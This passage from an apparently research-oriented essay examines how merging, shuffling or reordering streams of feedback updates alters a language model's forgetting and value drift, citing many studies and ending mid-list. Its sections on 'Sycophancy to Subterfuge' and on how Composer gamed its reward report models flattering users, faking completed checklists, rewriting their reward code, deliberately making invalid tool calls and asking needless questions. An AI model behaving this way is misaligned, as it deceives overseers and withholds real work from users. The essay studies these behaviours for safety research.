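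The last row shows what a laboratory would get by pooling and shuffling a stream. On the most recent task, the pooled model would be a fair substitute for the real one, with a loss of 0.332 against 0.439. On all older tasks it would do far better than the real model, so a study that used it to measure drift would miss most of the drift. This experiment used a tiny model and only four facts per task, so a large model trained on varied feedback should show a smaller gap.

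Reordering can also leave one measure almost unchanged while altering another. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three models of about a billion weights each on three tasks: classifying statements by central banks, answering school science questions, and arithmetic. Each task had 500 examples, or about 31 optimizer steps. They repeated the training with the tasks in reverse order. After each task, they measured the KL divergence between the trained model's next-token predictions and the original model's on a fixed set of prompts.

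| Model | Final drift, original order | Final drift, reversed | Final accuracy, original order | Final accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8.02 | 7.45 | 32.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 3.27 | 3.36 | 59.1% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.80 | 3.17 | 48.5% | 50.3% |

Arithmetic caused the largest jump in drift for every model, whether it came first or last. In the original order it came last, so Qwen and Llama stayed close to their starting points until then. Gemma ended with far more drift than the other two in both orders, but Qwen and Llama swapped places. Qwen's final drift hardly depended on the order, while Llama's changed by 0.63, several times the variation between seeds.

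Gemma drifted almost equally far from the original model in both orders, but its accuracy was nearly nine points higher in the reversed one. The correlation between drift and accuracy was −0.85 in the original order and only −0.29 in the reversed one. Paula and colleagues did not measure how far apart the endpoints were, and two models can move equally far in different directions. A laboratory that checks the result of a condensed stream only by its distance from the original model could easily accept a model with different values.

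### How much ordinary training erases

Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, then on summarizing and creative writing, mathematics accuracy fell from 26% to 10% in the smallest model and from 46% to 30% in the second smallest. In an archived run with a 4-billion-weight model, it fell from 76% to 8%. On TRACE, a benchmark of eight very different tasks, they found a milder loss of about 7 points per earlier task.

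In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) find far less forgetting in the kind of training that developers use than the severe forgetting reported in most of the earlier papers they list. They used 12 public benchmarks to compare almost 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of further training. They counted the questions that a model got right before the stage and wrong after it, and subtracted the number that lucky guesses would explain. For example, if accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, luck alone should turn about 2% of the answers from right to wrong.

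Comparing models question by question matters because gains on some questions can hide losses on others. In Wu's experiment, the model with the memory table solved 68 of 128 maths problems, against 71 for the original. It failed 10 problems that the original had solved, and solved 7 that the original had not. Two final models with the same average score can therefore differ on many of the questions they solve.

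By this measure, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of cultural and general knowledge, and clearly improved mathematics. Training base models on worked reasoning caused similar forgetting and larger gains. Reasoning training changed instruction-tuned models very little on small datasets, with varied results on large ones. Larger models generally forgot less.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement:

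- **What the test measures.** Harmon and colleagues test knowledge from pretraining, which a model has usually met in many different texts. Continual-learning benchmarks mostly test a skill that the model picked up from a few thousand examples shortly before.
- **How narrow the new data are.** Among the models that Harmon and colleagues tested, those trained only on code reasoning forgot a lot, while the OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mixture, forgot less. Benchmarks usually train on one narrow task at a time.
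- **How many rounds follow.** Harmon and colleagues measured the effect of one stage, not of a long series of them.
- **Which models are available.** They studied models that developers had chosen to release, and a developer is unlikely to release a model that has visibly forgotten a lot.

Both sides are partly measuring a change in the form of answers. Harmon and colleagues found that some code-trained models put their answers inside Python programs or gave a number where the test required a letter. After training on the seven languages, Wu's model with the shared adapter solved 32 of the 128 maths problems, but the number of answers the grading program couldn't read had risen from 56 to 96. The model with fresh merged adapters, trained on the same data, solved 94 and gave 33 unreadable answers.

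The format of the training data also affects what a model keeps. Su and colleagues found that continued training on plain documents lowered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's average score across nine tests from 31.4 to 29.6, while an instruction-style version of the training raised it to 33.7. A test of values should therefore distinguish a model that has changed its stance from one that no longer answers in the expected format.

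A stream of user feedback resembles both kinds of experiment. Feedback on tone or length arrives in every update, so the model keeps relearning those lessons, and merging or shuffling updates should have little effect on them. A lesson about a rare situation may come up in only one or two updates, so it is more like an early task in a benchmark. Order matters most for these rare lessons, and many of the choices that reveal a model's values probably come up just as rarely.

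### The model's record of what came last

Two models that give the same answers can still differ internally because of the order in which they were trained. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in sequence on six sets of questions and answers about famous people. They had replaced each name with a random string so the model couldn't use what it already knew. They then asked the model what each string meant and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it runs.

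The average activations for the six sets lay along one direction in the exact order of training. A simple classifier on the activations could tell people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people it had not been trained on. Training again on one of the older sets moved it to the "most recent" end of the line. This suggests that the activations mainly reflect how recently the model saw something, not when it first saw it.

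After training the model on the six sets in sequence, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it on all of them together, shuffled, for 30 more epochs. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, still clearly above the 50% expected by chance, and most of the decline came in the first few epochs. When they shuffled the six sets together from the start, the classifier did no better than chance. Shuffling late therefore does not produce the same model as shuffling from the start, even though the late-shuffled model has seen all the same data and more.

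For condensing, the important comparison is with the model trained on shuffled data from the start. A model trained on the full stream would probably retain some record of which topics came up recently, unlike a model trained on the pooled stream. This record is much weaker for individual examples. When every person appeared in both of two training stages and only the type of question differed, the classifier reached about 60% accuracy, and the signal vanished after mixed training.

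It is unclear whether this affects behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model to report which of two stages a string came from with about 80% accuracy, so the model can access this information. They don't claim that models use it in normal operation. If models did, for example by favouring recent feedback over older feedback that contradicts it, training on the full stream and on a condensed one could lead to different choices on the questions where users had changed their minds.

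### Replaying old data

The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into each new round of training. Some methods store the original examples, while others have the earlier model generate substitutes. The anchoring method Li and colleagues used is a variant that copies the earlier model's probabilities for every possible next token, not only the token it chose. In a two-task comparison, copying the probabilities gave an average loss of 0.237, while copying only the chosen tokens from the same generated answers gave 0.291. Replaying stored real examples gave 0.336.

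Replay makes order matter less. In the experiment with four sets of facts, anchoring cut the gap between learning D first and learning it last from 1.68 to 0.09. A laboratory can use replay to reduce the effects of reordering only if the deployed stream uses replay too. Otherwise, the condensed stream produces a model that remembers more than the deployed one. In the forward order, the laboratory would measure an average loss of 1.11 where the real stream ends at 2.93, and would wrongly conclude that the stream causes little forgetting.

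If the deployed stream uses replay, condensing the stream changes how the replay works. The anchoring method makes a new frozen copy of the model at every boundary between updates, 432 times in the full stream and 36 in the condensed one. Each copy preserves the model's current behavior, including any forgetting that has already happened.

Li and colleagues show that, for an ordinary left-to-right model, the probability that an answer to a prompt has any given property, such as being a refusal, can change by at most √(KL/2) across one boundary. Here KL is the divergence between the frozen copy's and its successor's distributions over whole answers to that prompt. A KL of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. Small permitted changes can add up over hundreds of boundaries. A condensed stream has fewer boundaries but more training between them, and whether it drifts further than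 the original stream is an open question. The guarantee covers only the stored prompts and, more loosely, prompts similar to them.

Replay may preserve the form of a behaviour better than its substance. When Li and colleagues anchored the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model to its earlier answers to mathematics problems, 89% of its final answers were in the required format, against 0.3% without anchoring. But only 24% were correct, against 30% without anchoring. With the 4-billion-weight model, anchoring preserved both format and accuracy. Replay could affect values similarly, keeping a model's refusal phrases while its judgement about when to refuse changed. A test that checks only for refusal phrases, like the one Kim and colleagues used, could miss this.

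Averaging a model's weights from before and after training needs no old data, but it isn't a dependable alternative. Harmon and colleagues tried it on three models, and for two of them, mixing in even a small share of the earlier weights made the results worse.

A laboratory that merges updates can avoid much of this trouble by keeping the data in order of arrival instead of shuffling them. If it merges twelve updates this way and keeps the same small optimizer steps, the latest data still come last, and the model can forget older lessons as it would have in the full stream. When the deployed stream uses replay, the merged one should mix in old examples in the same proportion and of the same age. Storing new examples for replay only at the end of each merged update would leave the replayed data up to 60 hours out of date.

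## Curricula and the lasting effects of earlier training

Because of forgetting, a model best retains what it learned last. Early training can still matter by changing how the model responds to later training. If it does, shuffling a stream of feedback or moving its first month to the end changes the experiment, because the model is in a different state when it receives the same feedback.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when in training a model acquires its values. They used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They trained each model with the usual SFT followed by preference optimization, and tested checkpoints along the way.

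### When a model takes on its stances

Their test has 550 questions that call for a judgement, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They adapted the questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries. The model answered every question five times at each checkpoint, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these estimates, for example 0.5 support, 0.4 neutral and 0.1 oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and found 92% agreement.

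The study used two measures of change. *Drift magnitude* is the change in a stance's probability from the start to the end of a training stage, so a rise in support from 0.40 to 0.55 is a drift of 0.15. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before a stance's probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its most extreme value.

SFT changed the stances a lot, and quickly. When the Llama model with 3 billion weights trained for three epochs on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, its neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, or about a quarter of the first pass through the data. The same model trained on Alpaca became more supportive of immigration (0.15) but hardly more neutral (0.01). These shifts matched the stances in the data. Among the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were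 supportive, although both sets are meant to teach general helpfulness.

For the second stage, the researchers used two popular preference datasets and three methods. PPO trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then rewards the language model for answers that score well, with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT version. DPO skips the separate model and shifts the probabilities of the paired answers relative to the SFT version. SimPO drops that reference too, and stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage changes a model's values very little. These are the changes in the probability of a neutral answer after training on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback:

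| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

"Very little" understates the change. The model became less neutral in all nine cases, and SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27. The direction also varied by method, since PPO raised support on climate change by 0.20 while DPO raised opposition by 0.10. Drift times were mostly short here too, but that is weak evidence of stability, because a stance that barely moves is always close to its most extreme value.

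Even so, the second stage clearly changed the model's values less than SFT did. This might be because early training fixes a model's values too firmly for later training to change them, or because the later data contains little that bears on values. Bhatia and colleagues found that the paired answers in both datasets usually took the same stance and differed in tone or length. So they generated their own pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it, and trained the 3-billion-weight Llama model on them.

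With these pairs, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers supported it. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, because the model had rarely given such answers after SFT. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction (0.00 and −0.02). The researchers attribute this to PPO's KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger drifts.

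Later training can therefore change values if the data contain a clear contrast. But under DPO the size of the change depends on where earlier training left the model, so the order of training matters. This dependence also creates a problem for merging updates if each update uses the previous version as its reference, much like the frozen copies in the anchoring method. When user feedback always pushes the same way, twelve updates that each move a stance by 0.02 move it by 0.24 in total, whereas one merged update with a single reference might move it by only about 0.02. Merged training would then miss the slow drift that occurs in the deployed model.

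The experiment can't show what would happen in another order, since SFT always came first. SFT may dominate because of its position, because its data had clearer stances, or because it is a stronger form of training.

### A false order effect

Training a model in one direction and then the other can show whether its history changes how easily its values move. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained the model with LoRA in three phases, using either risky, safe, then risky answers or safe, risky, then safe answers.

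They measured emergent misalignment with eight harmless questions, each answered 50 times. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

In the first results, earlier training appeared to strongly affect how the model responded to later training. Training on risky advice quickly misaligned the model, but five steps of training on safe advice (40 examples) undid most of the damage. The model then stayed aligned through a second phase of risky advice, so the safe examples seemed to have protected it.

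Then the researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to a similar length and repeated the training, the second phase of risky advice misaligned the model again, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

They don't explain why length had this effect. The recovery may have been fast partly because longer answers contain more training signal. If a safe answer is three times as long as a risky one, 40 safe examples contain as many tokens as 120 risky ones. That wouldn't explain why the model then resisted the second round of bad advice. They describe the corrected result in words and a graph, report no repeats with other seeds, and used only eight questions. Since Zhang and colleagues' scores were noisy even with 24 questions, the size of the corrected effect is quite uncertain.

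A laboratory could easily make the same mistake with a real stream of feedback, because feedback from different months differs in length, language, topic and format as well as in the values it rewards. If the laboratory swaps January and March and gets a different model, it might conclude that early lessons about honesty are hard to undo, when the cause is that January's answers were longer. It could check for this by also swapping two blocks of data that reward the same values but differ in length. If that swap changes the measured values just as much, the original result is only weak evidence that early lessons about honesty are hard to undo.

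Internal signs could not replace matched data. Earlier work had linked the onset of emergent misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn, around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour. Later phases had many smaller turns, both when the model was getting better and when it was getting worse.

### Rebound and relearning

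A theory from May 2026 predicts that history does leave a trace, even when the model's answers no longer show it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from S, the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, and work out how one step of SFT changes it. Their general formula is long. It becomes simple if an answer is a single token and all the training data concern one question:

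ΔS ≈ η · S(1 − S) · (drive + rebound)

drive = Σ p(i) · (a(i) − m(i))

rebound = (1 − S) · Σ m(i)² − S · Σ a(i)²

Here p(i) is the share of training examples with answer i. The model gives answer i with probability a(i) when it answers in an aligned way, and with probability m(i) when it does not. SFT raises the score of each answer in proportion to how often it appears in the data, which produces the *drive*, and lowers it in proportion to how often the model already gives it, which produces the *rebound*. The rebound happens only during training steps, so a model left alone does not revert.

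The sums of squares measure how narrow a set of answers is. Σ a(i)² is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words, and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ways of refusing. If two models both give aligned answers 90% of the time and have ten equally likely misaligned answers, the rebound is 0.1 · 0.1 − 0.9 · 1 = −0.89 for a model with one fixed refusal and 0.1 · 0.1 − 0.9 · 0.1 = −0.08 for a model with ten equally likely refusals. Training on data that favour neither side would therefore weaken the first model's refusals about eleven times as fast. The rebound has the opposite sign for a mostly misaligned model, so bad behaviour should be just as reversible as good behaviour.

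Huang and colleagues can't measure these quantities in a real language model, so they tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B behave as the theory predicts, using three seeds for each. They trained a model in one direction, for instance on safe answers to dangerous requests, and then in the opposite direction, on unsafe answers. The model quickly returned to its baseline, however long the first stage had lasted. The same happened when they first misaligned a model and then trained it on good answers.

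Llama and Gemma were also trained on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to varied styles. Among models with the same safety rate, those trained on less varied answers lost their safety faster in a second stage of training, even when that stage used only ordinary instructions with no harmful content.

Huang and colleagues' most relevant experiment adds a third stage, which repeats the data of the first. It starts from checkpoints whose scores had fallen back to roughly their level before any of this training. Models that had spent longer in the first stage learned faster in the third, which the paper calls the *rehearsal priming effect*. The effect appeared with safe answers, misaligned answers, and film reviews that taught the model to be positive or negative. A model that had been misaligned and then repaired could therefore become misaligned again within a few steps.

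The answer-length problem can't easily account for this. All the models got the same data in the third stage and differed mainly in how long the first stage had lasted, so a difference in length between good and bad answers would affect all of them. But the trace may be partly stylistic, because the third stage used the same kind of text as the first. A better test would be to teach the same values again in a different style and see whether the advantage remains. The theory covers only SFT, and it assumes that how training on one example affects another stays roughly stable, which may not hold over hundreds of updates.

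The return to baseline suggests that a reversed episode has little visible effect on the day-90 model, but rehearsal priming matters to a laboratory that continues training from it. If users reward flattery in January and the developer corrects it in February, the day-90 model may be honest but quick to relearn flattery. A condensed stream that merges the two months might produce an equally honest model with weaker priming, or none.

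### A broad rule first, or everything at once

A curriculum is a deliberately chosen training order, and engineers already try to optimize it. *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (Tang, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sorts tasks into groups, gives each group its own adapter, and automatically chooses the order within each group. It favours orders that start with complex tasks, move smoothly from one task to the next, and end with a task unlikely to damage what the model learned earlier. This method makes sense only if training order affects the result.

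For values, a natural curriculum is a general rule followed by its exceptions. A model might first learn to answer medical questions frankly and later learn not to recommend lethal doses. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, tested this pattern with a toy number-labelling task. In the first stage, models learned to label multiples of 2 or 5 "positive" and multiples of 3 "negative". The data contained no multiples of 4, and most models labelled them positive, like other even numbers. In the second stage, the models learned to label multiples of 4 negative, and the data again included examples from the other groups with their original labels.

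The models learned the exception, but their accuracy on the other even numbers fell and then partly recovered, even though the training data kept repeating the correct labels for those numbers. Accuracy on multiples of 5 usually fell less, although they also had the label "positive". The correction therefore mostly affected numbers covered by the same rule. In the medical case, the model might become evasive about ordinary prescriptions for a while.

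Park and Choi then compared this sequence with training on the second-stage data from the start, which teaches the rule and the exception together. The table shows the final accuracy over all four groups of numbers, averaged within each model family:

| Models | Full fine-tuning, rule first | Full fine-tuning, all at once | LoRA, rule first | LoRA, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.7% | 80.8% | 71.5% | 65.0% |
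| Gemma 3, three sizes | 80.0% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3, three sizes | 79.5% | 71.9% | 71.5% | 70.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B, five checkpoints | 76.8% | 60.1% | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, five checkpoints | 71.1% | 72.5% | 71.4% | 72.5% |

Learning the rule first helped in 14 of the 17 models and checkpoints under full fine-tuning, but in only 6 of 17 under LoRA. The same curriculum can thus be better or worse depending on the model and on which weights the developer trains, so a laboratory can't correct for it with a rule of thumb.

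The comparison is flawed because Park and Choi describe the schedules in two incompatible ways. In one, every run had 300 steps, so the rule-first runs spent only 150 on the final data. In the other, all runs had the same number of steps on the final data, so the rule-first runs had more training overall. Learning everything at once also differs from shuffling the two stages together. Multiples of 4 make up a quarter of the second-stage data but a smaller share of the pooled data, so a shuffled version would show the model the exception less often.

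### Early exposure that makes a skill last

Early training can also help a model retain what it learns later. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in three stages: general web text, then a target skill (music data or following instructions), then something else, such as chemistry. They varied how much of the target skill's data they mixed into the first stage. Most models had 135 million weights and trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text, and the researchers repeated the main comparison with models of a billion weights.

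In one experiment, researchers mixed anything from none to all of the music data into pretraining, then trained every model on music until it stopped improving. All the models ended this second stage with nearly the same loss on music, but after the chemistry stage that followed, those that had seen more music during pretraining had a clearly lower loss on music.

Those models had also seen more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model saw the music data exactly once. Some models saw all of it after pretraining, some saw all of it mixed into the web text, and the rest saw some of it at each point. The more music data a model saw early, the worse it was at music straight after the second stage, but the better it retained music after the chemistry training. The largest music set, at 300 million tokens, was only about 3% of the size of the web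 text.

They explain this with a simple network in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, u and v. The gradient for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to u, so a feature whose weights both start at zero stays at zero. Pretraining on web text alone never builds the features used only for music, so later training on music has to alter features that are also used for web text, and the chemistry stage overwrites those. If pretraining includes some music, the music-only features form, and the chemistry stage doesn't change them because it doesn't use them. Real networks rarely have features at exactly zero, so the effect there should be a matter of degree.

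These results all measure loss on text, and pretraining a tiny model is very different from updating a deployed one. If the mechanism carries over to values, though, a value taught in one concentrated burst is more fragile than the same value taught by examples spread thinly among other data. Pooling a stream of small updates spreads the examples in this way.

### A curriculum that ends in cheating

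In an older experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on a curriculum of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. Early tasks rewarded agreement with a user's political views. In a later one, the model could alter a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete. The final task, held out from training, gave the models access to the code that computed their reward. Models trained on all the earlier tasks rewrote that code in a small share of attempts. Training them to stop the early forms of cheating reduced the rewriting but did not eliminate it.

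The order of tasks probably matters because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model tries. Suppose a model cheats on a hard task once in 10,000 attempts and each batch contains 1,000 attempts. About nine batches in ten then contain no cheating. If training on easier tasks first raises the rate to one in 100, each batch contains about ten examples on average. When all the tasks are mixed from the start, the easy ones can still raise the rate, so a long run might reach the same result. A short or heavily condensed run might not reach it, and its model would then look safer than the one it stands in for.

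### Which results would survive shuffling

The link between the stances in the data and those of the model is the safest of these results. Bhatia and colleagues measured it within single datasets, without a sequence of phases. If a laboratory shuffles a stream whose stance on a topic stays constant, the model should end up with about the same stance. If users' views change over the 90 days, probably only the deployed model will lean toward the newer views.

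Shuffling the data in the three-phase experiments would remove the switching. In the length-matched runs of Rao and colleagues and the reversals of Huang and colleagues, the last phase largely decided how the model behaved. A shuffled run has no last phase, so the model would learn from safe and risky advice at the same time and probably give some of each. The false immunity from the long answers would disappear too, but only because there would be no second attack to resist.

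Rehearsal priming is harder to predict. A shuffled model has also seen the misaligned answers, so it may relearn them quickly. But in the experiments the effect grew with the length of an uninterrupted first stage, and shuffling breaks up such stages. Nobody has compared shuffled and staged models at matched scores.

A shuffled run would certainly not reproduce the temporary errors that follow a correction, even if its final model is about right. In the number task, accuracy on the other even numbers fell before it recovered. In a live stream, people use the model during each dip of this kind. They might react to a model that has suddenly become evasive, and their reactions would enter the next update.

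Feng and colleagues' fixed-budget experiment comes closest to directly testing shuffling. Its conditions range from training on all the music data in a block after the web text to mixing all of it into the web text. The fully mixed model expressed what it had learned from the music data less strongly but retained it better. Huang and colleagues' experiments on narrow data suggest a similar effect, because a pooled batch is more varied than five hours of feedback on whatever users happened to be discussing. Both sets of experiments used conditions very different from a real stream of feedback, but they suggest that a laboratory that shuffles 90 days of feedback and then continues training from the endpoint will underestimate how easily later updates can change the deployed model's values.

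## Update frequency when the feedback comes from the model's own behaviour

Merging small updates into larger ones may be harmless when the training data are fixed in advance. But feedback on a model's own answers has to be collected on a recent version, because a few updates later the model may no longer give the answers that users judged.

Users' opinions also change over 90 days, but the problem would exist even if they didn't. If the same people always reacted the same way to the same answer, their feedback would still depend on which version of the model wrote the answers they judged.

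### Why feedback goes stale

Cursor's older product, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain why they train it on fresh reactions. They use the policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which to move the weights so that the average reward J rises:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

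Here s is the situation (the user's code), a is the suggestion, R is its reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion. E is the average over suggestions made by the current model. Once training changes the weights, the stored suggestions come from a previous model, so the formula no longer strictly applies. Cursor therefore deploys the new version and collects new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

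In principle, reweighting can correct old data. If the old version gave an answer 10% of the time and the new one gives it 40% of the time, each stored copy should count four times. But in a language model's answer, the probability ratios of the individual tokens multiply. If the new version makes every token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times as likely, so a few answers can dominate the average. Developers usually cap the ratios, which keeps training stable but makes the gradient less accurate. Reweighting also can't provide feedback on answers that the old version never gave.

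Conversations add another difficulty, because the value of a message depends on what the model does next. For example, asking a buyer what matters most to them achieves little if the model ignores the reply. If a newer version uses the reply well, the same question becomes valuable, but it is still rated as useless in feedback from the old version.

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, studied this in a *batch-online* setting, in which a developer deploys a model, logs conversations for days or weeks, retrains on the log and deploys again. They used each log to train a second model to predict how a conversation would turn out after a given message if the current version of the language model wrote the rest of its side. They then used these predictions to train the language model. They warn that repeating this last step on the same old log can quickly push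 the language model toward responses unlike any in it.

The method was tested on six negotiation games, with four rounds of 400 conversations each. The other negotiator, standing in for the user, was a model that never changed. The average score, which rewards good deals reached quickly, rose in every game on scenarios held out from training. In a game about dividing a pool of items, it rose from 0.52 to 0.70. In some games the gains levelled off or slightly reversed once nearly every conversation ended in a deal.

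In two of the games, the trained models also revealed their own priorities less often and made more use of what the other side had told them. This is close to a change in values, though training rewarded only the final deal. The change came from several rounds of training on the model's own conversations, but the experiment compared training methods rather than update frequencies, so it doesn't show whether one large round would have had the same effect.

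### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code for users. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how the company retrains it on their reactions:

1. Software in the editor records what users do after each answer, such as whether they keep an edit or send a dissatisfied reply.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and converts the reactions into rewards.
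3. The training program computes from these rewards how to adjust all the weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the new version, and the cycle starts again.

Cursor trains on feedback from real users because it can simulate a programmer's computer far more accurately than it can simulate the programmer. It keeps the whole cycle to about five hours so that nearly all the feedback concerns the version it is training. The signal is still noisy, and progress requires large batches. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor therefore pools a lot of data within each update but avoids pooling data across updates, as a condensed stream would.

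In tests on live users, the retrained Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor reports no comparison with a slower cycle, so these gains show that training on user reactions works, but not that updating every five hours is better than every five days. The right interval may also depend on the task. Composer's users currently react within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours, which would make feedback rarer and more informative.

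### How Composer gamed its reward

In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore teaches the model to show nothing when p is below 25%, as its designers intended. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

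Cursor originally discarded every training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. With Tab's reward values, a task with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Training therefore unintentionally favoured invalid calls on tasks that the model was likely to fail, and Composer started making them deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

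The other gap involved edits. Part of the reward depended on the code the model wrote, so the model could avoid the risk of a lower reward by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Composer began to do this, and nothing in the reward reversed the incentive. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

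Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users complain when it cheats, which alerts the developer to the problem. I find this convincing for broken tool calls, which annoy people, but much less so for flattery, since users who enjoy being flattered have no reason to complain. As they acknowledge, the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and a developer who studies value drift can't assume that it does.

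Repairs to the reward function also make it harder to condense the updates. Cursor's reward function changed partway through the stream, so the early updates reinforced behaviour that later ones punished. If a laboratory pooled all the feedback and scored it with the repaired reward, the model would never be trained towards that behaviour and then away from it.

### One flaw over 54 updates

At one update every five hours, 54 updates take about eleven days. Suppose that at the start 1% of a model's answers are needless clarifying questions. Because of a flaw, the reward gives these answers 1.1 on average and all other answers 1.0. Suppose also that each update trains the new version to reproduce the old version's answers in proportion to how often they occurred times their reward. Each update then multiplies the odds of a needless question by 1.1, so after n updates

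odds = (1/99) · 1.1ⁿ

If a laboratory covers the same eleven days with fewer updates, and trains each one on proportionally more answers, it gets very different models:

| Updates in eleven days | Original updates merged into each | Needless questions at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 1 | 63% |
| 27 | 2 | 12% |
| 18 | 3 | 5% |
| 6 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 54 | 1.1% |

The single update uses 54 times as much feedback as each original update, but the extra feedback only makes the estimate of the 10% advantage more precise. In the full stream, each version starts from the previous version's habits, so the advantage applies 54 times.

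The rise in needless questions under the full stream would also be hard to detect as it happens. They take about 25 updates to reach 10% of answers and about 48 to reach half, and no single update adds more than 2.4 percentage points. If the developer tests 500 answers from each version, the standard error of the difference between neighbouring versions is about 3 points when the share is near half. Most tests between neighbouring versions would therefore find no significant change, but a comparison with the version from eleven days earlier would show the problem at once.

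A laboratory could try to make up for the missing updates by raising every reward to the 54th power in the merged update. This resembles raising the learning rate when merging optimizer steps, and in this example it gives exactly 63%. But it magnifies noise, so an answer that got a reward of 1.2 by luck would count about 19,000 times as much as an ordinary one. The method also assumes the advantage stays at 10% for all eleven days, but users may lose patience as the questions multiply. It also can't reproduce a trick that appears only in, say, version 30, because the first version's answers contain no examples of it.

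### When more rounds correct the reward

More frequent updates can also reduce gaming. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers often score answers with a learned reward model, as in PPO. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, when the reward model stays fixed, the language model usually shows *overoptimization*, meaning that its predicted reward keeps rising while its quality as judged by people rises only for a while and then often falls.

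In iterated RLHF, the developer retrains the reward model on answers from newer versions of the language model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimization shrank with each iteration because the learned reward models came closer to the gold one. The improvement began to level off after three iterations, and some overoptimization always remained. Restarting the language model from its base version at each iteration was the most robust approach, but it left less room for optimization.

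Whether a merged run shows more or less gaming than the full stream therefore depends on where the flaw is. If the flaw is in a fixed rule, like the one that discarded broken tool calls, each extra update compounds the gaming, so a merged run understates the drift. If the flaw is in a reward model that has not yet seen the newest answers, extra rounds of feedback correct it, so a merged run may contain more gaming than the full stream. Restarting from the base version would stop the compounding in the example above, because every update would start at 1%, but Cursor's cycle adjusts the weights of the version in use.

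### Offline, periodic and online training

The most direct comparison of update frequencies comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-weight Gemma model on up to 200,000 choices between pairs of answers. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for the people who choose. They compared these methods:

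- **Offline.** The starting version writes all the answers. The researchers train a reward model on the choices and then train the language model against it.
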